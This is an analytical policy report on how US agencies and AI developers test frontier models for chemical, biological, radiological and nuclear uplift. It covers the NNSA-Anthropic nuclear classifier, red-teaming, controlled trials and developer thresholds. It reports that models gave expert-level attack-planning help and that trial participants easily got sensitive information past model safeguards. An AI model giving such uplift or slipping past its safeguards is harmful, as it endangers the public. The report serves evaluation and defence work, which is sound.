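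The formula assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try, which may be wrong. Someone who would have given up at the first difficult textbook might carry on if a model kept answering their questions. If the share who try rises from a0 to a1, the extra successes become N × (a1 × s1 − a0 × s0). If that share doubles in the example from 1% to 2%, the result is 1,000 × (0.02 × 0.003 − 0.01 × 0.001) = 0.05 extra attacks a year, or one every 20 years instead of every 50. The 10 additional people who try account for more than half of these extra attacks.

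Those newcomers may be less capable than the people who would have tried anyway. If their chance of success were only 0.15%, the extra attacks would fall to 0.035 a year, or about one every 29 years. Even a model that didn't improve anyone's chances could cause more attacks by encouraging more attempts. If the share doubled and the chance of success stayed at 0.1%, there would be one extra attack every 100 years, but an ordinary uplift test would show no effect.

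Nobody is in a good position to measure this encouragement. Test participants have already agreed to attempt the task, so a test can't show who would have attempted it on their own. Developers can see conversations in which someone moves from curiosity to planning, but not what that person would have done without the model. The FBI might learn that from interviews after an arrest, if agents ask about it.

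This calculation should also be done separately for each kind of adversary. Suppose that only 20 insiders intend to carry out an attack, that 1% of them try each year, and that their chance of success is 20% without the model and 21% with it. Without the model, they would carry out one attack every 25 years, four times the rate of the 1,000 people in the main example. The model would add only one more every 500 years. On these numbers, the government should give priority to beginners when it tests models, even though insiders should be its first concern when it screens laboratory staff.

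### How far to trust the estimates

History is a weak guide to small probabilities. Ten attempts a year for 30 years would make 300. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 74% chance that none would succeed. If each had a 1% chance, there would still be a 5% chance that none would. Thirty years without a success is therefore not enough to reliably distinguish a difficult weapon from one that is ten times easier, and real attempts vary more than these hypothetical ones.

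The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they include the people who succeeded, got caught or boasted. People who quietly gave up left no file, although testers would want to know why they gave up. Agencies can miss large groups too. Senate investigators found in 1995 that American intelligence had paid almost no attention to Aum before the subway attack, although the movement had an office in New York.

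Outside researchers can rely less on old cases by making forecasts. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen and includes two fictional scenarios. Testers could use such scenarios without waiting for declassified files, and later events will show which predictions were wrong. Intelligence agencies could make their own forecasts in secret and have a reviewer with a security clearance check the results.

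Testers also usually can't see the secret sources behind a profile, and intelligence judgments can be badly wrong. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

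Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question directly. He later admitted that he had made the story up. A similar informant's story about a terrorist group using a chatbot could lead AI testers to spend a year testing for the wrong adversary. If several reports repeated his story, the testers would have no way of knowing that they all came from him.

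Testers can't correct for this by assuming that agencies always exaggerate, because the same agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. It would be safer to test against several adversaries and to ask how many independent sources support each profile and who disagrees with it. Since 2007 the intelligence community's standards have required analysts to explain how good their sources are and how confident they are, so this information should exist.

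Disagreement tends to disappear when someone shortens a secret report for a wider audience. In 2002, the Energy Department's enrichment experts correctly doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The classified estimate recorded their dissent, but the public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed. Readers could not tell that these included the government's leading experts on enrichment.

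## Testing for nuclear and radiological uplift

The Energy Department, whose enrichment experts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, is the natural agency to test AI models for nuclear risk. It employs the specialists, and the law puts it in charge of nuclear weapons secrets. A company may have no lawful way to find out whether its model has described a nuclear weapon correctly. This problem is smaller in biology, because most of what scientists know about pathogens is published in journals.

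The department's claim is weaker for radiological weapons and for the theft of nuclear material, where regulators and the FBI have much of the relevant knowledge.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives nuclear secrets their own legal category. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the category covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Anything the government has declassified is exempt. The department has government-wide authority over this information, according to its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), so other agencies must follow its rules. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the department's Office of Classification decides whether nuclear information belongs in the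 category.

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is instead "born secret". The law covers it from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In theory, a chatbot could create Restricted Data by combining published papers.

Their main precedent is a 1979 case. Howard Morland, a writer, had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The Energy Department sued, conceding that the science was public but arguing that nobody had put certain ideas together before. A judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

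Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a bomb might well break the same law. They also think that if users could extract the information from an open-weight model, its parameters might count as Restricted Data. Both ideas are untested. The criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson warn that a company's published statements about nuclear risk could count against it here, even if it tried to prevent misuse. The department seems to have been more restrained in practice than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), since revised, it could classify privately generated information only if the secretary or deputy secretary decided to do so personally and in writing.

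The rule against commenting on classified information probably matters more to developers. The 2013 regulations barred people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information that had become public, and the current ones still contain a "no comment" policy. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a Los Alamos physicist whether the model got the physics right in a transcript. If the model's answer contains Restricted Data, the physicist can't say so. She also can't safely correct only the wrong answers, because her silence about the others would reveal that they were right.

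An AI company could hire a retired weapons designer, but secrecy rules would still apply to the designer. The practical solution is for government staff with clearances to question the model and judge the answers.

### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share sensitive nuclear information in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and believed that no frontier model had run in a top-secret environment before. The pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to last until February 2025. It began six months before President Biden's memorandum gave the NNSA this job, so it did not depend on that memorandum, which President Trump later rescinded.

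In a top-secret environment, testers can ask the questions that worry them and compare the answers with real designs. But Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, so the public doesn't know whether either model gave dangerous help.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. The list was presumably controlled but unclassified, meaning that people without clearances could handle it under certain rules. It helped Anthropic recognize worrying conversations without learning the secrets behind the indicators.

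Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Testing it was difficult because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its best evidence. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 synthetic ones, a figure from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

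Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on a portion of Claude's traffic. Real conversations were messier than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

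The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were entering worrying prompts and did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the red-teamers were trying to sound dangerous, while a real plotter might try to sound like a student. Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching someone who was really trying to build a weapon.

A classifier can flag people who seem to be asking about weapons, but it does not measure uplift. Only the secret red-teaming could show whether Claude's answers would have helped them.

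### What 300 prompts can prove

In the test with synthetic prompts, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmless, but these figures allow an estimate. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Of the slightly more than 300 prompts, roughly 80 were therefore harmless.

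The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but it could still raise them on others. If its true false-alarm rate were 1%, it would have a 45% chance of raising none in a test of that size.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

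**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small**

The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, so the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/80, or just under 4%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) At that confidence level, the test rules out a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10, but not one that wrongly flags one in 30. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A company that screens millions of conversations would want a much lower rate still.

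The detection rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed about 12 of roughly 230 harmful prompts, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 3% to 9%.

Both calculations assume that the prompts resembled real conversations, and the false alarms about the Middle East show that they didn't entirely. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds of testing. If the company reused prompts that had guided the revisions, the final score would be too high. Anthropic rightly called the results preliminary. They justified a trial on real traffic, but not suspicion of a particular user.

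### Whether a chatbot makes much difference

Some specialists doubt that chatbots matter much to the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because the science is old. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a bomb on paper. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work.

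Phillips had no plutonium, which a chatbot could not have supplied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, consulted experts for its *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security. The experts considered access to high-quality nuclear material the main obstacle, ahead of knowledge.

Inspectors also concentrate on nuclear material because enriching uranium or extracting plutonium usually requires large facilities or gives off traces that instruments can detect, whereas a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025).

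Governments can obtain nuclear material, but they also employ scientists, so they have less need for a chatbot's help. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons without one. A state with a weapons program might save some time by using a chatbot, but it is unlikely to depend on one run by an American company that can read its questions.

Allison and Herzog are more worried. They argue that AI could help produce nuclear material and design weapons, and could supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that specialists learn on the job and rarely write down. Developers don't need to intend this, because a model trained to be good at mathematics, coding and engineering for paying customers will also be better at weapons problems. A government that once considered a bomb too difficult to build might then reconsider.

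To show how such a change could affect secret programs, they propose a simple index:

**RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)**

The index is P, a proliferator's ability to avoid detection, minus D, the world's ability to detect one. A positive result means that a secret program will probably stay secret. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. AI is assumed to raise P smoothly along an S-shaped curve, while D is assumed to jump after crises, as it did when international inspectors gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

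A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the difference in timing matters. Suppose P rises by 5 points a year and D jumps by 10 points every five years. P catches up with D in year 8, and proliferators have the advantage until D jumps again in year 10. Allison and Herzog present their own numbers as a way of organizing the problem, not as a forecast, so the index can't settle the argument with the sceptics, who would dispute how fast P is rising.

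The sceptics have the better case on terrorists building nuclear bombs, because someone without fissile material can't build one, however good the advice. The reply to them is stronger for a country with some nuclear industry and too few weapons specialists. But testing American models before release would give limited protection against such a country, which could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

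### Radiological weapons

The sceptics' argument about material is much weaker for radiological weapons. Hospitals, oil companies and food processors use radioactive sources, and most of the relevant information is not Restricted Data. Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigators used a forged license to buy radioactive material in a sting operation that the agency reported in 2022, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back to the sellers.

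One large public experiment also suggests that a model could help more with radiological weapons than with nuclear ones. Researchers from Amazon and a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts across all four CBRN fields (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The radiological participants had taken at least one college course that covered radiation but had not completed a physics degree. They wrote an attack plan for a fictional lone extremist with $7,500.

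One group planned using internet search and another used the model. A third planned without the model and then revised its plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans on some measure by at least 10% of the scale, with a statistically significant difference in each case.

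| | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional adversary | Lone extremist with $7,500 | Black-market smuggler with $75,000 |
| Task | Plan an attack | Obtain nuclear material and take it across a border |
| Material uplift | Yes | No |
| Model-assisted plans in which experts rated the instruction expert-level or better | 68% | 26% |
| Average rated chance of success with the model | 23% for delivering the weapon | 8% for completing the plan |

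The radiological field was the only one of the four with confirmed material uplift. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that participants wrote from scratch. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

The nuclear result is less reassuring than it looks. Participants had to plan a smuggling operation, so the test did not measure whether the model would help someone design or build a weapon. With about 45 people in each nuclear group, it could also have missed a modest effect. All of the success rates are experts' guesses about plans that nobody could try out. They are more useful for comparing plans than for estimating how many attacks would succeed.

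Because the test used a smuggling scenario, the graders had to know how smugglers work and how radioactive material behaves, but not how to build a warhead. A company can therefore run this kind of test without the NNSA.

### Theft and sabotage

The Frontier Model Forum reached the same conclusion about theft in January 2026, after a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there said the two most severe outcomes were the theft of nuclear material usable in a weapon and sabotage that released a large amount of radiation from a nuclear facility. Researchers can study both without knowing how a weapon works.

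The Forum listed three ways a model might help an attacker: piecing together scattered public information about a site, improving an attack plan, and writing convincing messages to deceive the staff. These abilities are not specifically nuclear, so the danger is hard to find by testing a model on nuclear physics. A model that fails questions about reactors could still write a convincing email in the plant manager's name.

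Researchers who avoid weapons secrets will still run into other restricted information, because many details of guards, barriers and weak points at nuclear sites are sensitive or classified. The Forum acknowledged that this makes it hard for developers to design realistic tests. The sites' owners and regulators have that information, so they need to take part.

| Subject of the test | Secrets that testers would need | Agencies with the most relevant knowledge |
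|---|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear weapon | Restricted Data | NNSA |
| Stealing nuclear material | Security plans for the site | Nuclear Regulatory Commission for civilian sites, Energy Department for its own, FBI for past thefts |
| Sabotaging a power plant | Security plans for the site | Nuclear Regulatory Commission and FBI |
| Misusing a radioactive source | Few, mostly about storage and transport | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, state regulators and FBI |

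The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could test for uplift using the mock attacks it already runs on power plants, in which a trained team tries to get past the guards. It could have one team plan an attack with a frontier model and another plan without one, then compare the plans before either was tried. If the team with the model did much better, the commission could change its official description of the attackers that every plant must be able to repel. For radioactive sources, better license checks would stop a buyer like the GAO's investigators even if a chatbot had helped with the application.

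The FBI could contribute evidence about thieves, smugglers and disloyal employees. The U.S. Code makes it responsible for investigating all suspected crimes under the Atomic Energy Act, and according to the National Archives' *Classification 117*, it has filed these cases separately since 1946. Some of those files could show testers what insiders found difficult and how investigators caught those insiders. The bureau's WMD coordinators could also warn plant staff about AI-written messages on their existing visits to industry. But neither the FBI nor the commission was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce.

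The Forum also suggested that it may be better to concentrate on strengthening security at nuclear sites than on testing models. Its members are AI companies, which would benefit from leaving much of the work to others. The advice is still good for preventing theft, since stronger security protects nuclear material whichever model a thief uses, including models that nobody has tested. It is less useful against a state that makes its own material.

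### Other developers

Anthropic offered its approach as a blueprint for other companies and planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* lists Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the Forum's other members. It is unclear how many of them have used Anthropic's approach. The Forum has a workstream on AI and nuclear risk, but publishes its material only after experts have checked that it would not help an attacker.

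OpenAI has close ties to the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), but most of the published work is about using its models for research. In August 2025 its reasoning models began running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos that scientists at Livermore and Sandia also use, according to the agency's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Weapons scientists who use a model every day will learn a lot about what it can do, but they are not measuring how much it would help a beginner.

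OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos on biological risk. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, it said it expected the partnership to lead to safety work on all the CBRN risks. In 2024, OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear specialists question a version of its o1 model without safety training, using unclassified information. They could check whether the model knew difficult material from the open literature, but because the test was unclassified, they could not compare its answers with secret designs.

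There is no clear public record of another developer going through nuclear tests like Anthropic's by November 2026. This is weak evidence that none has, because the NNSA could take part in CAISI's classified tests without announcing it.

The NNSA may also lack the equipment to test every developer's models. The Department of Energy's *AI* page says that it leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models. Yet the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says that one reason for a federal investment in the agency is that its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models". The $28.4 million investment, which began in December 2025, also has to pay for wildfire tracking and a radiological emergency tool.

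## Testing for chemical and biological uplift

Chemical and biological testing has no obvious lead agency, whereas nuclear testing has the Energy Department. Most of what a tester needs to know is in journals, textbooks and patents, and people use it every day to make vaccines, pesticides and plastics. Neither field has an equivalent of Restricted Data, so no agency can claim responsibility for the testing because it controls the secret information.

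This openness lets a university run a good test without security clearances. It also makes uplift harder to detect, because the comparison group can look up much of the information the model can provide.

### What each agency knows

The CDC knows how the most dangerous pathogens behave and which laboratories hold them. The National Institutes of Health funds much of the country's biological research. The Department of Agriculture covers diseases of crops and livestock, which testers can easily overlook because most scenarios involve killing people. In Amazon's trial, for example, Gupta and colleagues considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, which would exclude an outbreak that ruined every pig farm in Iowa.

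Army laboratories in Maryland study defenses against biological agents at Fort Detrick and chemical agents at Aberdeen Proving Ground. Their scientists have handled substances that very few civilians are allowed to possess, so they are well placed to judge whether a plan would work. The Energy Department's laboratories have biologists, powerful computers and a little experience running trials with human participants. Los Alamos ran one trial with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

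Oversight of industrial chemicals is patchier. Homeland Security used to set security standards for plants that held dangerous chemicals, but Congress let that program lapse in July 2023. Callahan told GZERO Media the following year that it "would be great" to have it back.

The FBI has less scientific expertise than the other agencies but knows more about suspects. Its case files and its WMD coordinators' visits to local laboratories could help testers choose a realistic adversary. The bureau could also help them grade the results, because a scientifically correct plan can still fail if a suspicious purchase leads to an arrest.

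In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues had scientists score the technical side of each plan and a separate panel score the operational side, including the chance that the authorities would stop the plot. The panel's members had studied terrorism or organized crime, or had long experience in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. For chemical weapons, the model did not improve the technical side. It did help people improve the operational side of plans they had already written, which a panel of only chemists could easily have missed, but the gain was too small to count as material uplift.

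### Homeland Security's 2024 report

Callahan's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office came closest to bringing all this knowledge together. It finished its report on AI in April 2024 and published it in June. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office worried that public AI tools would make it easier to learn how to make and deliver a weapon. It also worried that someone might use a "cloud lab", which carries out experiments for remote customers, to make part of a weapon without entering a laboratory or giving a real name.

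FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the recommendations. The ones that bear most directly on testing were:

- a government standard for evaluating models, with set questions and thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers
- training on CBRN threats for evaluators and red-teamers who passed a background check or held a clearance
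- a common framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterward
- shared rules among federal agencies on what to classify

The office also wanted to keep the most sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that AI could train on. The training for red-teamers was probably its best idea, because it would have given police and intelligence agencies a regular way to pass on what they knew about plots. Callahan told FedScoop that the developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

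The recommendations were not binding. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would look for ways to carry them out through existing coordination groups, but the office's future was already in doubt. In October 2023, Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* had reported that the office would close that December unless Congress acted. It survived that deadline. After leaving the department in 2025, Callahan argued in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* for keeping it.

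Congress instead split about $375 million of the office's programs among other parts of the department, according to the statement that accompanied the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gets about $217 million, including training and a biological support program. The Science and Technology Directorate gets about $54 million for research. The department's policy office takes over CBRN risk assessment, the work closest to AI vetting, and has $33 million for that and for planning detection systems.

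The spending bill passed the House on 30 April 2026 and became Public Law 119-86, according to the budget blog fedbudgetguy. The March text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gave the accompanying statement the same effect as a conference committee's statement, which agencies normally treat as instructions. The statement directs the secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator and brief Congress on how to keep the office's work from deteriorating.

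Coyle pointed out in May that the law that created the office and put an assistant secretary in charge of it still needed rewriting. The office had therefore closed in practice but was still in the statute. Nobody in the department is publicly responsible for the 2024 recommendations on AI.

### Four kinds of test

Testers have four main methods, which the table lists from the least realistic to the most.

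| Test | What testers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and computer tasks | Give the model problems with known answers | Whether the model lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need | What a person could do with the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists question the model | Whether the model can give a dangerous answer at all | Whether a beginner could get it, or find it elsewhere |
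| Controlled trial at a computer | Compare people with and without the model on planning or analysis | Uplift in written work | Practical skill |
| Laboratory trial | Compare people with and without the model on harmless physical tasks | Uplift in practical skill | Obtaining materials, keeping the work secret and using a weapon |

More realistic tests are usually slower, but they do not always cost much more. In an essay published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on a laboratory trial puts its cost at $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known set of questions, cost $0.4 million to create, and that another set, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million.

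A question set is easy to reuse on each new model until models become too capable for it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Before then, companies could cite a poor score as evidence that a model was not dangerous. A score above the experts' is not enough to establish whether a model is dangerous.

Newer test sets measure how well a model carries out tasks. *ABC-Bench* gives AI agents software tools and multi-step tasks, such as designing DNA fragments. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reached the 92nd percentile of human experts on fragment design, though the percentiles are coarse because so few experts took the test. These tasks are closer to real research than a quiz is, but a person or robot still has to do the physical work.

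Red-teaming finds dangerous answers that a fixed list of questions would miss. But a virologist who gets an alarming answer has shown only that the model can give one. She knew what to ask and could tell that the answer was right, and a beginner might not be able to do either. Red-teaming also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much she could have found with a search engine.

Controlled trials compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. In an early trial by the RAND Corporation, 15 teams planned biological attacks. Gupta and colleagues note that the teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans than the teams without it. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so the result has little bearing on current models.

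Trials with later models have found large effects on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using mid-2025 AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken.

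The comparison with experts is a little unfair to them, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. The comparison between novices with and without AI is much stronger evidence. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

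### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone.

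Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The group also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial.

The five tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants made a harmless virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. They received a goal for each task and no instructions. They had to pick materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

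To complete the core sequence, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Very few participants did, and those with AI did no better than those without it.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) | 27.0% | 12.0% |
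| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

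AI was least useful for assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group submitted their first requests faster, they were no more likely to ask for the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description.

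Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so under the model's assumptions the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

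The researchers' estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 three times, once for each core task, would give a much higher figure, implying that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing.

### Why the trial is inconclusive

The main result depends on the nine people who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8% instead of 5.2%, higher than the other group's 6.6%. The ratio of the two actual rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the model cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

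A trial this size could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. If AI tripled the odds, the chance would still be only 73%.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people that each group would need:

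**n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²**

Here p0 and p1 are the completion rates without and with AI. The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 6.6% and 12.3%, the study would have needed about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, roughly four times as many as took part.

The trial is evidence against the worst fears about mid-2025 models. If AI had turned most beginners into competent virologists, even a trial of 153 people would have clearly shown it. Based on the pooled estimate, an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for a typical task. A smaller effect could still matter for a very destructive attack.

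The conditions of the trial could also have biased its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and no need to hide, advantages a real plotter might lack. They practiced each skill separately, and the DNA task was simpler than the real task would be. On the other hand, many used AI poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photo of a failing experiment is often the quickest way to get useful advice. The people who used AI most did not do better at growing cells.

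The trial also measured how often beginners succeed without AI, which earlier writers had only guessed at. This rate roughly stands in for one term in the calculation of extra attacks. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The need for practical skill may therefore protect the public less at this step than Callahan and others hoped, and more at the later ones.

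The author writing for METR says that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

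### Trials with newer models

The models the participants used were more than a year old by November 2026. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, compares the laboratory trial with the fourfold uplift on computer tasks and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is the most natural reading because the two trials used models of about the same age. The gap could narrow if machines do more of the physical work. In two earlier projects described in the review, researchers connected GPT-4 to automated equipment that carried out chemical reactions.

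No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 seems to have published results. Two trials at a computer have.

In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues found less uplift in biology than in the other three CBRN subjects. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. They gave the biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon and the chemical plans 11%.

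The chemical result illustrates that a model can give expert-level instruction without providing uplift. The model's chemistry advice was about as good as its radiological advice, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. This may be because people planning a chemical attack could find similar advice online.

The trial's rule for material uplift was also strict, and the researchers made it stricter by correcting for testing many measures at once. Strict rules help scientists avoid claiming false discoveries, but they also make a test more likely to miss a real danger, which safety testers have more reason to worry about.

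The AI company Reflection published a smaller trial in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either a pre-launch version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, without knowing which, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report describes the trial as not statistically significant and limited to one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

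Kimi K3 is a leading AI model, so Reflection measured how much Beam would add to the risk from existing models, not how much AI adds to what people can do with the internet alone. This comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, because Kimi K3 would still be available if Beam were withheld. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, nobody measures the total increase in risk. If each new model raised a beginner's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the chance would almost double after seven releases.

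### The developers' thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone has run a conclusive trial. Most set thresholds in advance and apply stronger safeguards to a model when they can no longer rule out that it has reached one.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* of June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because a model might save an expert team months of work on an existing weapon without being able to help the team invent a new one.

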